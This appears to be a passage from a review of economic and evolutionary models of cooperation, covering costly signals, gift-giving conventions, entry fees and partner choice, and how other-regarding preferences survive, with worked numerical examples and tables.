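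Zapechelnyuk and Zultan (2008), in *Altruism, Partner Choice, and Fixed-Cost Signaling*, build their model on a difference of this kind. Players can help a partner at a cost to themselves, and everyone would rather take help than give it, but some players, the helpers, can keep up mutual help in a long relationship. Helpers want to pair with each other, but partners are anonymous, so they can't be chosen by their past behaviour. Zapechelnyuk and Zultan show that a reliable signal always exists. Its cost need not vary with type, because helpers gain more from a long relationship than non-helpers do. This is the reasoning behind K = 4 in the example, and it means that cooperators don't need a special talent for signalling.

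Hopkins (2014), in *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling*, looks at what an altruist might bring to a long relationship. Some researchers believe that altruism grew out of mentalizing, the process of understanding what other people think and feel, while others believe that it is a costly signal of good genes. Hopkins argues that the two explanations are stronger together. Altruists who can mentalize have a larger advantage over non-altruists when they can signal their type and get better partners, even after subtracting the signal's cost.

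Part of the advantage comes from the relationship itself. Hopkins models it as a repeated game with private monitoring, in which each partner has only its own imperfect information about what the other did. Mutual suspicion can end such a relationship even if nobody cheated. Hopkins finds that mentalizing raises the payoffs of both partners. In the b and k game, if two mind-readers cooperated for all five rounds while an ordinary pair stopped cooperating after three, the mind-readers would earn 10 each instead of 6. Unlike m, the extra 4 is a material gain, and it can offset the cost of a signal.

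It's less clear why the mind-readers must be altruists. It seems a selfish person who reads minds equally well could enjoy the same good relationships and then cheat when it suited them. An earlier version, *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling*, considers this mutant and concludes that it cannot displace the altruists once their signalling is established. This is probably because helping others feels like less of a sacrifice to an altruist, so a selfish mind-reader would not compete as hard for the best partners. Whether that protects altruism in practice depends on how closely mentalizing and altruism go together, which is a question for psychologists.

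### Gifts at the start of a relationship

A long partnership gives little protection against people who can leave it. A cheat whose partner leaves after one round can find another and cheat again, earning 3 every round, while cooperating earns 2.

Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust and cooperation. To see how this could work with the numbers used so far, suppose that new partners each give a gift that costs K, that cooperators stay together for five rounds on average, and that cheats are rare and always find a new partner. A cooperator pays for a gift once in five rounds, while a cheat pays for one every round. The cheat earns 3 − K a round and the cooperator earns 2 − K/5, so cooperators do better when K is above 1.25.

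This is much less than the 3 that would keep cheats out altogether. When K is 2, a cheat still earns 1 a round, which is better than never having a partner. But cooperators earn 1.6, so cheats become rarer, and a selfish agent who understood the custom would stay with its partner and cooperate. The gift works here by making it less worthwhile to start again with a new partner, and it doesn't have to reveal anything about the giver.

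Carmichael and Macleod also predict that gifts may be goods with little use to anyone, even in small amounts. One reason is that a cheat who keeps starting new relationships keeps collecting gifts. If each gift is worth v to the partner who receives it, then by the same arithmetic the cost that deters the cheat is K − v instead of K.

| Cost of the gift | Worth to the receiver | Cheat's payoff per round | Cooperator's payoff per round |
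|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In the last row, the gift costs as much as in the third, but cheats are ahead again because they get most of their money back. A useful gift could keep cheats from getting ahead only if it were much more expensive. Cut flowers are a good gift on this view, because cheats gain little of practical use from the flowers they receive.

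### Two meanings of a gift

A gift can also help people who have no wish to exploit each other. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, studies a version of the stag hunt in which each of two partners stays in a relationship or leaves. If both stay, each gets what the relationship is worth to them, a value between 0 and 1 that the other does not know. A partner who leaves gets w, and one who stays while the other leaves gets nothing.

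Doubt about whether a partner will stay leads more people to leave, which increases the doubt. Suppose w is 0.3 and everyone who values the relationship above 0.3 plans to stay. A partner then stays with probability 0.7, so staying is worthwhile only for people who value the relationship above 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If only they stay, the threshold rises to 0.53, then 0.63, 0.81 and past 1, so everyone leaves. In general, nobody stays if w is above a quarter of the highest possible value. Below that, there is a stable state in which some people stay. At w = 0.16, for instance, people who value the relationship above 0.2 stay.

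Better alternatives can therefore make people worse off. At w = 0.16, the average player gets about 0.42, while at w = 0 everyone stays and the average is 0.5.

Quillien then lets each partner send a gift, at a cost of K, before deciding. Someone who is about to walk away gets w whatever the partner does, so they gain nothing by being believed and have no reason to send a gift. The signal is therefore honest even though it costs everyone the same. But a person who has received a gift without sending one can't tell whether the giver will stay anyway or only if the gift was mutual. Quillien finds that exactly two conventions are stable, and each removes this doubt.

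A gift means "I will stay if you sent one too" under the conditional convention and "I will stay whatever you do" under the unconditional one. Both conventions are possible at w = 0.3 and K = 0.05, where nobody would stay without gifts.

| | Conditional convention | Unconditional convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends a gift | those who value the relationship above 0.38 | those who value it above 0.67 |
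| Who stays | those who both sent and received one | those who sent one, and those who received one and value the relationship above 0.3 |
| Chance that both partners stay | 38% | 35% |
| Stable when | w < 1 − 2√K | w < (1 − K)/2 |

When gifts cost little, the conditional convention works with more tempting alternatives than the unconditional one does. At K = 0.02, it works up to a w of about 0.72, while the unconditional convention fails above 0.49. When gifts are expensive, the reverse is true. At K = 0.2, the unconditional convention works up to w = 0.4, while the conditional one fails above about 0.11. So we would expect people to give small gifts in exchange and large ones as a declaration. In Quillien's simulations, cheap gifts were likewise mostly conditional and costly ones mostly unconditional.

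The simulated populations had 300 agents and ran for 25,000 generations, starting with agents who gave nothing and always walked away. Costly gifts evolved if their cost wasn't too high and w was neither very low nor very high. Quillien also let agents send free gifts, to test whether costly gifts evolved only because there was no free alternative. Free gifts helped populations leave the state where everyone walks away, as in Robson's secret handshake. When w was above a quarter, though, cooperation based on free gifts kept collapsing, and agents very rarely stayed after receiving only a free gift. Agents who plan to leave can also send free gifts, so a free gift gradually stops being a sign that the sender will stay.

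The unconditional convention gets started more easily. A lone agent who gives a gift and stays whether or not it receives one can do well if the others happen to respond to gifts, and chance can produce such responses even in a population where no one has ever received a gift. A lone conditional giver never gets a gift back, so it loses what it gave and then leaves. Quillien found that small populations sometimes reached the conditional convention anyway, through random fluctuations.

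The gift's value to the receiver makes no difference in this model. Agents meet once and receive gifts whether or not they send them, so no one can gain an advantage by collecting them. Quillien therefore needs another reason why people would use generous gifts rather than some other costly signal. For example, people may notice useful things more readily, and they have an interest in keeping their partners healthy. Carmichael and Macleod's prediction that gifts will be useless fits places where people can easily change partners. Where people rarely change partners, a useful gift weakens the signal less.

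In Quillien's game, a gift shows how much the sender wants the relationship, which isn't the same as a prosocial preference. Players have no temptation to cheat a partner who stays. Players who send a gift and stay are pursuing their own interest, as are those who leave.

### Patience as the hidden type

In games where players gain by cheating, patience can take the place of a cooperative disposition. Lie-Panis and André argue this in *Cooperation as a signal of time preferences* (2022), and Lie-Panis and Hilbe start from the same setting in *Cooperation investments*. A long-lived actor meets a series of strangers, called choosers. Each chooser can trust the actor, which benefits the actor by b. The actor can then repay the trust at a cost of k or keep everything. Later choosers know what the actor did the last time someone trusted the actor.

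Actors differ in their discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains if it comes one round later. In Lie-Panis and Hilbe's example, the benefit of being trusted, b, is 1, and the discount factor is 0.75 for patient actors and 0.25 for impatient ones. Repaying trust secures the trust of the next chooser, which is therefore worth 0.75 to a patient actor and 0.25 to an impatient one. If repaying costs 0.5, patient actors repay and impatient ones cheat.

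Cooperating is now the signal. Choosers trust newcomers if enough newcomers are patient, keep trusting those who repay, and avoid those who cheated. This depends on some actors cheating. If all of them repaid, a bad reputation would not be evidence of an actor's type, so choosers would have no reason to avoid anyone who had one, and actors would then have no reason to repay.

Suppose next that repaying trust costs 0.9, which is too much even for patient actors, so cooperation fails. Lie-Panis and Hilbe let actors make a single investment of K beforehand, which lowers the cost of repaying to 0.5. Learning a trade, a language or a partner's habits might have this effect. An investment that nobody can see is worthwhile for patient actors as long as K is at most 0.75, but choosers still have to take a chance on newcomers.

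If choosers can see the investment, it can also serve as a signal. An impatient actor who invests will cheat the first chooser and never be trusted again, so the benefit is worth 0.25 to it at the time of investing. A patient actor expects to earn 0.5 in every round from then on, which is worth 1.5 at the time of investing. So when K lies between 0.25 and 1.5, only patient actors invest, and choosers can safely trust those who do. If K is 0.25 or less, everyone invests, and choosers learn nothing from it. K is the same for both types, but patient actors get a long series of benefits from investing and impatient actors get only one, as in the five-round partnership.

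Making the investment visible also helps choosers. Half of the actors in the example are patient, so without a signal, a chooser who gains 1 from a repaying actor will trust a newcomer only if trusting costs at most 0.5. With an honest signal, trusting an actor who sends it is worthwhile at any cost up to 1.

Lie-Panis and Hilbe tested this in simulations with 50 actors and 50 choosers who copied more successful players. The results only partly supported the theory. At K = 1.375 and a trust cost of 0.75, cooperation appeared only when the investment was visible, and then at a low rate. At K = 0.375 and a trust cost of 0.25, visible investments led to less cooperation than hidden ones. Cooperation also died out at costs below the limits the equations give. There is always an equilibrium in which no one trusts anyone, and a population can end up near it. A signal that would work once people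 understood it may therefore be hard to establish.

These simulations let strategies spread but fix the share of patient actors, so they don't test whether patience itself would become more common. It probably would in the honest equilibrium, since at K = 1.375 a patient actor has earned back its investment after three rounds and impatient actors earn nothing. Patience is also the hidden trait in the 2021 model by Przepiorka and Diekmann, who focus more on how signalling affects a whole group.

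None of this requires anyone to care about others. A patient egoist sends the signal, repays trust and prospers. Choosers have reason to prefer a partner with prosocial preferences only in the last round, or when no later chooser could find out what the partner did.

### Charging a fee to enter

In the models so far, custom determines the signal and its price. In *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation* (Holdahl and Wu, 2023), an institution sets the price, for example by charging an entry fee to a zone or selling a label. Economists have mostly studied this kind of screening in religious groups. Holdahl and Wu apply it to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators fell behind defectors with signalling alone.

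In Holdahl and Wu's sequential game, one partner moves first and the other sees the move before responding, with each role equally likely. Conditional cooperators feel a reward m from mutual cooperation, which Holdahl and Wu assume is larger than the gain from cheating a cooperator. In the b and k game that gain is k, so the assumption is again m > k. A conditional cooperator therefore answers cooperation with cooperation, while a selfish second mover always defects.

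When types are hidden and agents meet at random, conditional cooperators decline until they are too few to cooperate, as they did when both partners moved at once. Suppose b = 3, k = 1 and m = 2. If more than a third of agents are conditional cooperators, everyone cooperates when moving first. Selfish agents cheat whenever they move second, so they earn 0.5 more on average. If the share is between a fifth and a third, only conditional cooperators cooperate when moving first, and they still earn less than selfish agents. Below a fifth, they stop cooperating and their decline ends. A larger m lowers this final share, because conditional cooperators are then willing to risk cooperating first when good partners are rarer.

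Now let the institution charge an entry fee K. Conditional cooperators who enter meet only each other and feel a gain of b − k + m = 4. A selfish agent who enters earns 2 by cooperating when it moves first and 3 by cheating when it moves second, for an average gain of 2.5. Any fee from 2.5 to 4 therefore admits conditional cooperators and keeps selfish agents out. (Holdahl and Wu state the lower limit as 3, but their proof and the rest of the paper use 2.5.) The institution charges the lowest fee that works and shares the proceeds equally among everybody, so the money doesn't affect the comparison between types.

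The fee still leaves members with 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, compared with 0 for selfish agents outside. Moving in sequence reduces the loss, because a cheat can exploit its partner only half the time, but doesn't remove it. Holdahl and Wu therefore let the children of members inherit membership for only a fraction 1 − p of the fee, much as a migrant may pay a lot to settle in a country where the children become citizens for free. Members do better than selfish agents if 2.5(1 − p) is below 2, so p must exceed 0.2. In general, p must exceed k/(2b − k). Below this level, selfish agents take over, however much cooperators enjoy cooperating.

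The strength of the felt reward also affects whether the institution separates people at all. The institution maximises total utility, including felt rewards, for only the current generation. When few agents are conditional cooperators, separating them always increases the total, because most or all of the possible cooperation is lost if everyone mixes. When more than a third are, even selfish agents cooperate as first movers if everyone mixes, but they would stop if separated. The institution then separates people only if the share of conditional cooperators is above (b − k)/m, or 2/m in the example.

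| Felt reward m | Share of cooperators at which the institution charges a fee | Long-run result if p is above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below one third | share moves up and down around one third |
| 4 | below one third or above one half | cooperators take over if they start above one half; otherwise their share moves around one third |
| 6 or more | any | cooperators take over |

A reward of 6 is three times what each partner gains materially from mutual cooperation. But cooperators don't need a reward that large to enter the zone or do well there. An institution that cared about later generations could keep charging the fee when m is only slightly above 1, and cooperators would still take over as long as p was above 0.2. The demanding condition on m comes from the assumption that governments are short-sighted, which Holdahl and Wu defend by pointing out that policy cycles are much shorter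 than a generation.

A discount for members' children is safe in the model because children always have their parents' type. Suppose instead that a few are born selfish. With p = 0.5, they pay 1.25 to stay in the zone and gain 2.5 by cheating whenever they move second, so they keep 1.25, while cooperators keep 0.75. The selfish members would multiply until members could no longer trust one another. Charging every child the full fee would keep the selfish ones out, but then the cooperators inside would again earn less than the selfish agents outside.

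## Which preferences survive when agents choose their own partners?

An entry fee can bring cooperators together, but they then have to earn it back. Agents who can refuse or leave partners may be able to sort themselves without a fee, depending on what they know about each other and what they want from a partner.

### People who blush

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, begins with blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes helps where trust matters. Frank argues more generally that people often gain by committing themselves to acts that will later look unattractive, such as honouring trust when they would gain more by cheating. A conscience can commit them in this way, but it attracts partners only if other people can detect it.

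In his model, honest people carry a visible but imperfect cue that is costly to inspect, and the result is a stable mixture of honest and dishonest people. The labels discussed earlier, which are right nine times in ten, can show why. When the labels were free, with b = 3 and k = 1, the population settled at about 92 per cent cooperators. Suppose instead that reading other people's labels costs 0.5.

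When half the population cooperates, reading labels raises the chance of a cooperative partner from 50 to 90 per cent. That is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so agents with a good label read them. Agents with a bad label don't, because nobody they would pick would accept them. Cooperators then earn about 1.0 on average and defectors about 0.5, so cooperators spread. When nine in ten agents cooperate, reading labels raises the chance only from 90 to 99 per cent, which is worth less than 0.3, so nobody reads them. Pairs then form at random, and defectors earn 1 more than cooperators.

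The switch comes at about 81 per cent cooperators, and the population stays near that point. The cost of looking therefore protects a minority of cheats, much as it did in the trust game of Güth and colleagues. Cooperators die out if they start below about 14 per cent of the population.

Frank's result depends on the cue staying informative. Wang and Wu point out that his model takes the cue's informativeness as given, and that this assumption is why similar types pair up. Nothing in the mechanism stops dishonest people from gradually acquiring the cue.

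### Random partners, seen and unseen preferences

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, pair agents at random instead of letting them choose partners, which gives a useful benchmark. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome gives the pair more in total. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where neither agent could raise its own material payoff by acting differently. In the b and k game, agents therefore cooperate when preferences are visible and defect when they are hidden.

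The argument for efficiency resembles the secret handshake argument. In both, newcomers cooperate only with each other. Mimics can't undermine that cooperation in this version, because observers see the preference itself rather than a signal of it.

Even a small chance of recognising other agents' types can make universal defection unstable. Suppose that each newcomer recognises a fellow newcomer with probability p, cooperates when it does, and otherwise defects. When two newcomers meet, each loses 1 with probability p and gains 3 with probability p, so each earns 2p on average. Natives earn 0, so newcomers do better however small p is. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, calls this instability surprising and shows that it depends on the signal being fully revealing when agents receive it. If the signal is almost uninformative, equilibria like universal defection stay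 stable no matter how often agents receive it. When newcomers are rare, for instance, nearly everyone who shows a weak sign of being a newcomer is a native, and cooperating with a native loses 1 and gains nothing.

### Morality when the sorting is given

Between random matching and free choice lies a case in which like meets like to some fixed degree. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep preferences hidden but let matching be assortative. They find that evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and morality. An agent with this preference, which they call homo moralis, chooses an action x against a partner's action y to maximise

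(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here π is the material payoff, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. The agent gets π(x, y), and would get π(x, x) if its partner acted the same way. The π(x, x) term is Alger and Weibull's version of Kant's rule to act as you could want everyone to act. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it does what would be best if everyone did it.

The stable degree of morality, κ, equals the index of assortativity, r, measured when the rival type is rare. In the b and k game, homo moralis gains κb − k in utility by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so it cooperates when κb > k. Setting κ = r gives back the condition rb > k.

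A public-goods example in Alger and Weibull's longer version of *Homo Moralis* (2012) helps show why κ must equal r exactly. Each of two partners contributes some amount x and receives the sum of both contributions minus a cost of x²/2. Homo moralis contributes 1 + κ, so a selfish agent gives 1 and a fully moral one gives 2. If r = 0.5, residents with κ = 0.5 give 1.5 and earn 1.875. A rare newcomer meets its own type half the time and earns 1.75 on average, whether it is selfish or fully moral. No newcomer can do better than the residents, because 1.5 is already the contribution that would earn a rare newcomer the most.

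Selfish preferences are therefore stable under random matching, in line with Dekel and colleagues, and generally lose out when r is positive and agents' payoffs depend on one another. But the model takes r as given, and its agents never choose or reject a partner. Alger and Weibull attribute r to people's tendency to deal with kin, neighbours, schoolmates and people of the same religion or culture.

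Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) found a counterexample to the published theorem in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*. In a game where the payoff depends mostly on the larger of two efforts, residents with κ = r = 0.5 choose an effort of 1.5 and earn 3.75. Newcomers who choose 1.45 or 1.55 with equal probability earn about 3.751. The failure is small, and Akdeniz and colleagues repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers can appear.

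Their other objection is harder to answer. The theorem assumes that both partners settle on the same action, but in some games partners do best by taking different roles. Wang and Wu give an example in which the partner in the better role earns 4 and the other earns 2. Suppose the roles are leading and supporting, and two leaders or two supporters earn nothing. A fully moral agent chooses what would be best if its partner did the same, so it leads at random half the time. If both partners do this, each earns 1.5 on average. If they instead tossed one coin to assign the roles, each would average 3.

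Akdeniz and colleagues find that homo moralis becomes unstable once partners can settle on different roles, while ordinary altruists who put a weight of r on their partner's payoff remain stable. In the b and k game the two types behave identically, since both cooperate when rb > k. Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment with hidden preferences explains human morality, because people behave morally towards strangers, where assortment by kinship is zero, and are better than other animals at working out what others want.

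### When the sorting can change

If the degree of sorting helps determine which preferences survive, it matters that sorting can itself evolve. *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* (Newton, 2014) shows that Alger and Weibull's main result fails when sorting evolves. Both inefficient behaviour and behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium become unstable.

The b and k game shows how severe this is. Suppose r is 0.5 and everybody cooperates, earning 2. A newcomer that defects and mixes at random meets almost only cooperators and earns 3. If instead everybody defects and earns 0, newcomers that cooperate and pair only with each other earn 2. Neither state lasts, because in both cases the newcomers earn more than everybody else. Wang and Wu note that Newton's moral types can prevail if they also pair only with their own kind, but Newton builds that pairing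 into the matching rule.

*Labelling, homophily and preference evolution* (Wu 2019) bases the sorting on visible labels, such as customs, languages and origins, that are imperfectly correlated with hidden preferences. Agents tend to meet others who share their label. Wu finds that this tendency interacts with the accuracy of the labels, so neither does much to sort agents by preference without the other. With the nine-in-ten labels and a population that is half cooperators, r is 0.64 if everyone pairs within their label. If only half of agents do so and the rest pair at random, r is 0.32, just short of the one third that cooperators need. The model still takes both the accuracy of the labels and the tendency to meet one's own kind as given.

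### Matches that nobody wants to leave

Wang and Wu study which preferences do well when agents choose their own partners. Everyone in a large population pairs up to play a two-person game. Partners can agree on how to play, and may toss a coin to assign roles, but the agreement isn't binding. It holds only if each partner, given its own preferences, wants to keep to it as long as the other does.

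An outcome is stable if every pair is playing a self-enforcing agreement of this kind and there is no blocking pair, meaning two agents who would both be better off leaving their partners and making such an agreement with each other. Stable outcomes always exist in Wang and Wu's large population, but in a small group they may not, because people can keep switching partners in a cycle.

By Wang and Wu's definition, a type succeeds if its material payoff is at least as high as any rival's in every stable outcome, whether the type is rare or common. This is more demanding than Alger and Weibull's test, which covers only rare newcomers.

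Selfish agents pass the test if the material game has a self-enforcing agreement that reaches the highest total payoff, and fail otherwise. In the game of leading and supporting, a coin toss for roles is enough, because neither partner gains by switching roles alone. In the b and k game, two selfish agents can't make a self-enforcing agreement to cooperate, so they earn 0, while any cooperative type that sorts itself earns 2.

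Efficient agents have the opposite preference and care only about the pair's total. They succeed in the b and k game when types are visible. An efficient agent paired with a defector gets a utility of 2 (its own −1 plus the partner's 3), but would get 4 with another efficient agent, so any two efficient agents paired with defectors will leave them and pair up. Altruists do better this way than under random matching, where they cooperate with defectors and cannot leave.

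Efficient agents fail where roles pay unequally. An efficient agent who supports a leader earns only 2, but has no wish to leave because the pair's total is already 6. Suppose that half the population is efficient and the other half cares about its own share. Half of each type is in mixed pairs, where the efficient partner always supports. If all other pairs toss a coin for the roles, efficient agents average 2.5 and their rivals 3.5.

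An agent with intermediate preferences adds some fixed fraction of its partner's payoff to its own. Whatever the fraction, such an agent does badly in at least one game, because two of them may still settle on an inefficient outcome.

### Two preferences that do well

Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that succeed in every game when types are visible. Both put one aim strictly ahead of another instead of averaging them.

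A morally constrained selfish agent wants the highest payoff for itself, but gets utility only from outcomes in which the pair reaches its highest total. Two such agents can therefore always agree on efficient play. If one is stuck in the worse role, it can leave its partner for another agent in the same position and toss a coin for the roles, so each gets half of the highest total on average. No pair can produce more than that total, so neither the population nor a rival can average more than half of it.

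A parochial efficient agent wants to maximise the pair's total payoff when its partner is of its own type, and gets no utility from a match with any other type. Such agents always leave other types for each other, and then play efficiently. One of them may accept the worse role, but the partner who gains is of the same type, so the type as a whole loses nothing.

The table compares the four preferences when types are visible.

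| Preference | What the agent wants | b and k game | Leading and supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | falls behind | succeeds |
| Efficient | the pair's total | succeeds | can fall behind |
| Morally constrained selfish | its own payoff, from efficient outcomes only | succeeds | succeeds |
| Parochial efficient | the pair's total, with its own type only | succeeds | succeeds |

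A successful type need not take over the population. Parochial efficient and morally constrained selfish agents earn the same among themselves, so a population can contain both. It can also contain several parochial types that ignore one another, and selection does not bring them together.

Wang and Wu even find a stable population whose members prefer partners of the other type. The population is split evenly between two types, and members cooperate with the other type and defect against their own. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 3. If one type grows to 55 per cent, some of its members have to pair with each other and get 3, which lowers the type's average to about 3.8, so it shrinks back towards half.

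### Leaving a partner without knowing who comes next

When types are hidden, agents see only labels. Everybody knows the mix of types within each label, but not which type a given person is. Two agents who want to leave their partners for each other must therefore allow for the chance that the new partner is a different type with the same label.

Wang and Wu use a cautious rule. When an agent offers an agreement to a particular type with a particular label, the offer counts as a reason to leave only if the agent making it is better off even when other types with that label also accept and then behave however they like.

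Their prisoner's dilemma shows that such offers can work. Half the agents are efficient and half selfish, all carry the same label, and everybody defects, so every pair's total payoff is 6. An efficient agent proposes cooperation to others of its kind. If its new partner is efficient, the total is 8. If a selfish agent accepts and defects, the total is 5 + 1 = 6, the same as before. The expected total is 7, so two efficient agents will leave their partners even though the offer doesn't keep selfish agents away.

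The morally constrained selfish agents do worse in the game of leading and supporting. Suppose that they make up 20 of every 100 agents, and the other 80 are a rival type that aims for the highest total with its own kind and always leads when paired with another type. Label A covers all 20 morally constrained agents and 30 rivals, and label B covers the other 50 rivals. Every agent with label A supports an agent with label B. The morally constrained agents each earn 2. The rivals earn 4 if they lead and 2 if they support, an average of 3.25.

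The morally constrained agents would like to leave and toss coins with each other. But only 40 per cent of the people with label A are of their type. With one of them, the coin toss brings 3. With a rival who leads whatever the coin says, it brings 2 when the coin tells the agent to support and 0 when it tells it to lead, an average of 1. The expected result of leaving is

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8,

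which is less than 2. So the morally constrained agents stay, and their type falls behind. Wang and Wu prove that this can happen whenever there is only one efficient division of roles and it pays the two partners unequally. The b and k game is not of this kind. There, a morally constrained agent stuck in mutual defection gets no utility from it, so it has nothing to lose by leaving.

Parochial efficient agents in the same position get no utility from supporting a rival, even though they earn 2 in material terms. If they leave and offer a coin toss to their own type, they get a utility of 6 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.4. Rivals who accept the offer can't spoil it, because a parochial agent gets nothing from a rival however the rival behaves. So the parochial agents leave, and the arrangement that trapped the morally constrained type breaks up.

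Wang and Wu prove that this works in every game. When parochial efficient agents are present, partners in a stable outcome always share a label, and play is efficient within every label that might include a parochial agent. Parochial efficient agents therefore average half the highest total payoff, and no rival type can average more.

Labels don't always have to reveal agents' types. In the game of leading and supporting, selfish agents are willing to toss a coin for roles, so they can share a label with parochial agents indefinitely, and both types average 3. In the b and k game, a stable outcome must give the two types different labels, because the only efficient outcome is mutual cooperation and a selfish agent would not keep an agreement to cooperate.

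### Sorting without a price

In the b and k game, parochial efficient agents end up with 2 each and selfish agents with 0. A signal that cost every type the same and kept selfish agents out would leave cooperators with −1 or less. Wang and Wu compare their mechanism to ordinary talk, in which behaviour conveys information, and contrast it with models in which agents incur a cost to reveal their types.

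In this model, the accuracy of the labels, rather than a signalling cost, stops selfish agents from passing as cooperators. Everyone has correct beliefs about the mix of types behind each label, and agents can change partners but not labels. Once the labels have settled, the question that costly signalling is meant to answer, why defectors don't simply copy cooperators, does not arise. Wang and Wu describe only the settled outcome, not how a population reaches it. They suggest informally that a population could get there if others can observe who leaves whom and how they behave afterwards, so that labels become finer over time.

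That takes time, and defectors profit in the meantime. Suppose that half the population is parochial efficient, half is selfish, and everyone starts with the same label. Pairs are random in the first round. The parochial agents cooperate, since they care only about partners of their own type, and earn 0.5 on average against 1.5 for the selfish. If everyone then learns how everyone else behaved, the parochial agents pair up, and after the second round they lead by 2.5 to 1.5 in total. If selfish agents can keep moving to places where nobody knows them, every round is like the first and the parochial agents never catch up. The mechanism therefore replaces the signal's cost with a need for reliable records of conduct, which may be reasonable to expect in a village but not among strangers in a city.

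### How much free choice the result needs

Wang and Wu assume that agents can change partners without friction. Because they require both partners to gain strictly, their result still holds if moving reduces utility slightly, but not if the reduction is larger. In the b and k game, a parochial agent stuck with a selfish partner gets a utility of 0. If a share q of the people with its label are of its type, leaving yields 4q. When moving reduces utility by 0.3, the agent stays put unless q is above 7.5 per cent. A rare parochial type would then fail to sort itself, although the theorem implies that it succeeds at any share. This brings back the familiar problem that cooperators do well once there are enough of them but struggle to get started.

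Agents in the model must also play with somebody. Wang and Wu say their analysis extends to agents who can stay single, provided being single is worse than any match. That condition fails in the b and k game, where a loner earns 0 and an exploited cooperator earns −1.

The oddest assumption is that utility depends on a partner's hidden type. A parochial efficient agent gets nothing from a partner of another type, even if that partner cooperates perfectly and the agent never learns its type. Wang and Wu argue that people do care about traits in a partner that they can't observe directly, such as empathy or a sense of responsibility. That is plausible for marriage and friendship, but the definition requires people to care whether a partner's preferences are the same as their own in every respect, which is less plausible.

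Agents who cared only about a visible label, such as an accent, would be more plausible but easier to exploit. They would be satisfied with any partner who had the accent, even a selfish one, and would have no reason to leave. The parochial type resists exploitation only because it values its partner's hidden type, and so keeps moving as long as it has a better chance of finding its own kind elsewhere.

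*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises another objection, which applies to almost all the models of preference evolution discussed here. These models let agents use only strategies that are in equilibrium given their preferences, and the paper argues that the case for other-regarding preferences can collapse without this restriction. In Wang and Wu's model, for example, two selfish agents can't agree to cooperate, because their preferences would lead them to break the agreement. If agents could follow any rule regardless of their preferences, a selfish agent might follow a cooperative one, and its preference would no longer matter. The paper proposes taking into account the mental effort that complicated strategies require. A preference is a compact guide that works in many situations, while having a separate rule for each situation takes more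 mental effort.

Wang and Wu argue that the usual experimental design, in which the experimenter assigns partners, can't show whether people have parochial efficient preferences. They propose letting subjects say how they intend to play and form pairs by mutual consent. Once the pairs have settled, the experimenter would measure how much weight each subject gives to the total payoff when dealing with their own partner and when making the same choice with someone else's partner. If subjects gave more weight to the total with their own partners, that would support the parochial account but not quite settle the matter, because people may also grow fond of partners they have chosen, whatever type those partners are.

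## Does sorting by costly signals leave people better off?

Agents in Wang and Wu's model sort themselves at no cost, but in most of the other models agents must send costly signals to be recognised. Even when signalling is worthwhile for each agent, it may not leave everyone better off. An agent may signal only because it would get a worse partner if it alone stopped, in which case everyone could be better off without the signal.

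### Matching by rank

Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela (2009), in *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals*, study a market with two sides, which they call men and women. Everyone has a hidden type, a number that might stand for wealth or ability. When a man of type x pairs with a woman of type y, each gets xy. Everyone chooses at the same time how much to spend on a signal. The man who spends most pairs with the woman who spends most, the next man with the next woman, and so on. Someone who spends b ends up with xy − b.

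A given signal costs every type the same, but higher types gain more from a better partner. Moving from a partner of type 0.5 to one of type 0.6 is worth 0.08 to someone of type 0.8, but only 0.02 to someone of type 0.2.

The easiest case is a very large market where both sides have the same mix of types. If higher types spend more, everyone pairs with a partner of their own type. Call the signal of type x β(x). Someone of type x who spends as much as type s gets xs − β(s), and they do best at s = x only if β rises at the rate x there. The lowest type spends nothing, so

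β(x) = x²/2.

Someone of type 0.8 therefore spends 0.32, gets 0.64 from the match and keeps 0.32. Imitating type 0.9 or type 0.7 would leave them with 0.315.

Signals thus use up exactly half of what each match produces. The average agent keeps E[x²]/2, where E means the average over the population. If nobody signals, pairs form at random, type x expects xE[x], and the average is E[x]². Signalling gives the higher average only if

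E[x²] ≥ 2E[x]².

Hoppe and colleagues express the same condition as a requirement that the standard deviation of types be at least as large as their average. The table applies this condition to three populations. In the exponential population, the share of people above x is e^(−x), so there are many low types and few high ones. In the long-tailed population, that share is e^(−√(2x)), which makes the top types rarer but much better.

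| Types | Average from sorted matches | Average after signals | Average with random matching | Share of people who gain from signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.25 | none |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Long-tailed, average 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 13.5% |

An agent of type x gains from sorting if x²/2 is more than xE[x], that is, if its type is more than twice the average. No one in the uniform population has a type that high, so everyone below the top type would prefer a world without signals. But no one benefits from stopping alone. If someone of type 0.8 did, they would get the worst partner and a payoff of zero.

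In any such population, fewer than half of the people can be above twice the average. Signalling leaves about 86 per cent of people worse off even in the long-tailed population, where it triples the average.

Signalling wastes less when only one side's types are hidden, as with Spence's workers. If everyone can see the women's types, only the men signal. In the uniform population, the men then keep 0.167 on average and the women 0.333, for a total of 0.5, the same as under random matching.

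### Smaller groups and coarser signals

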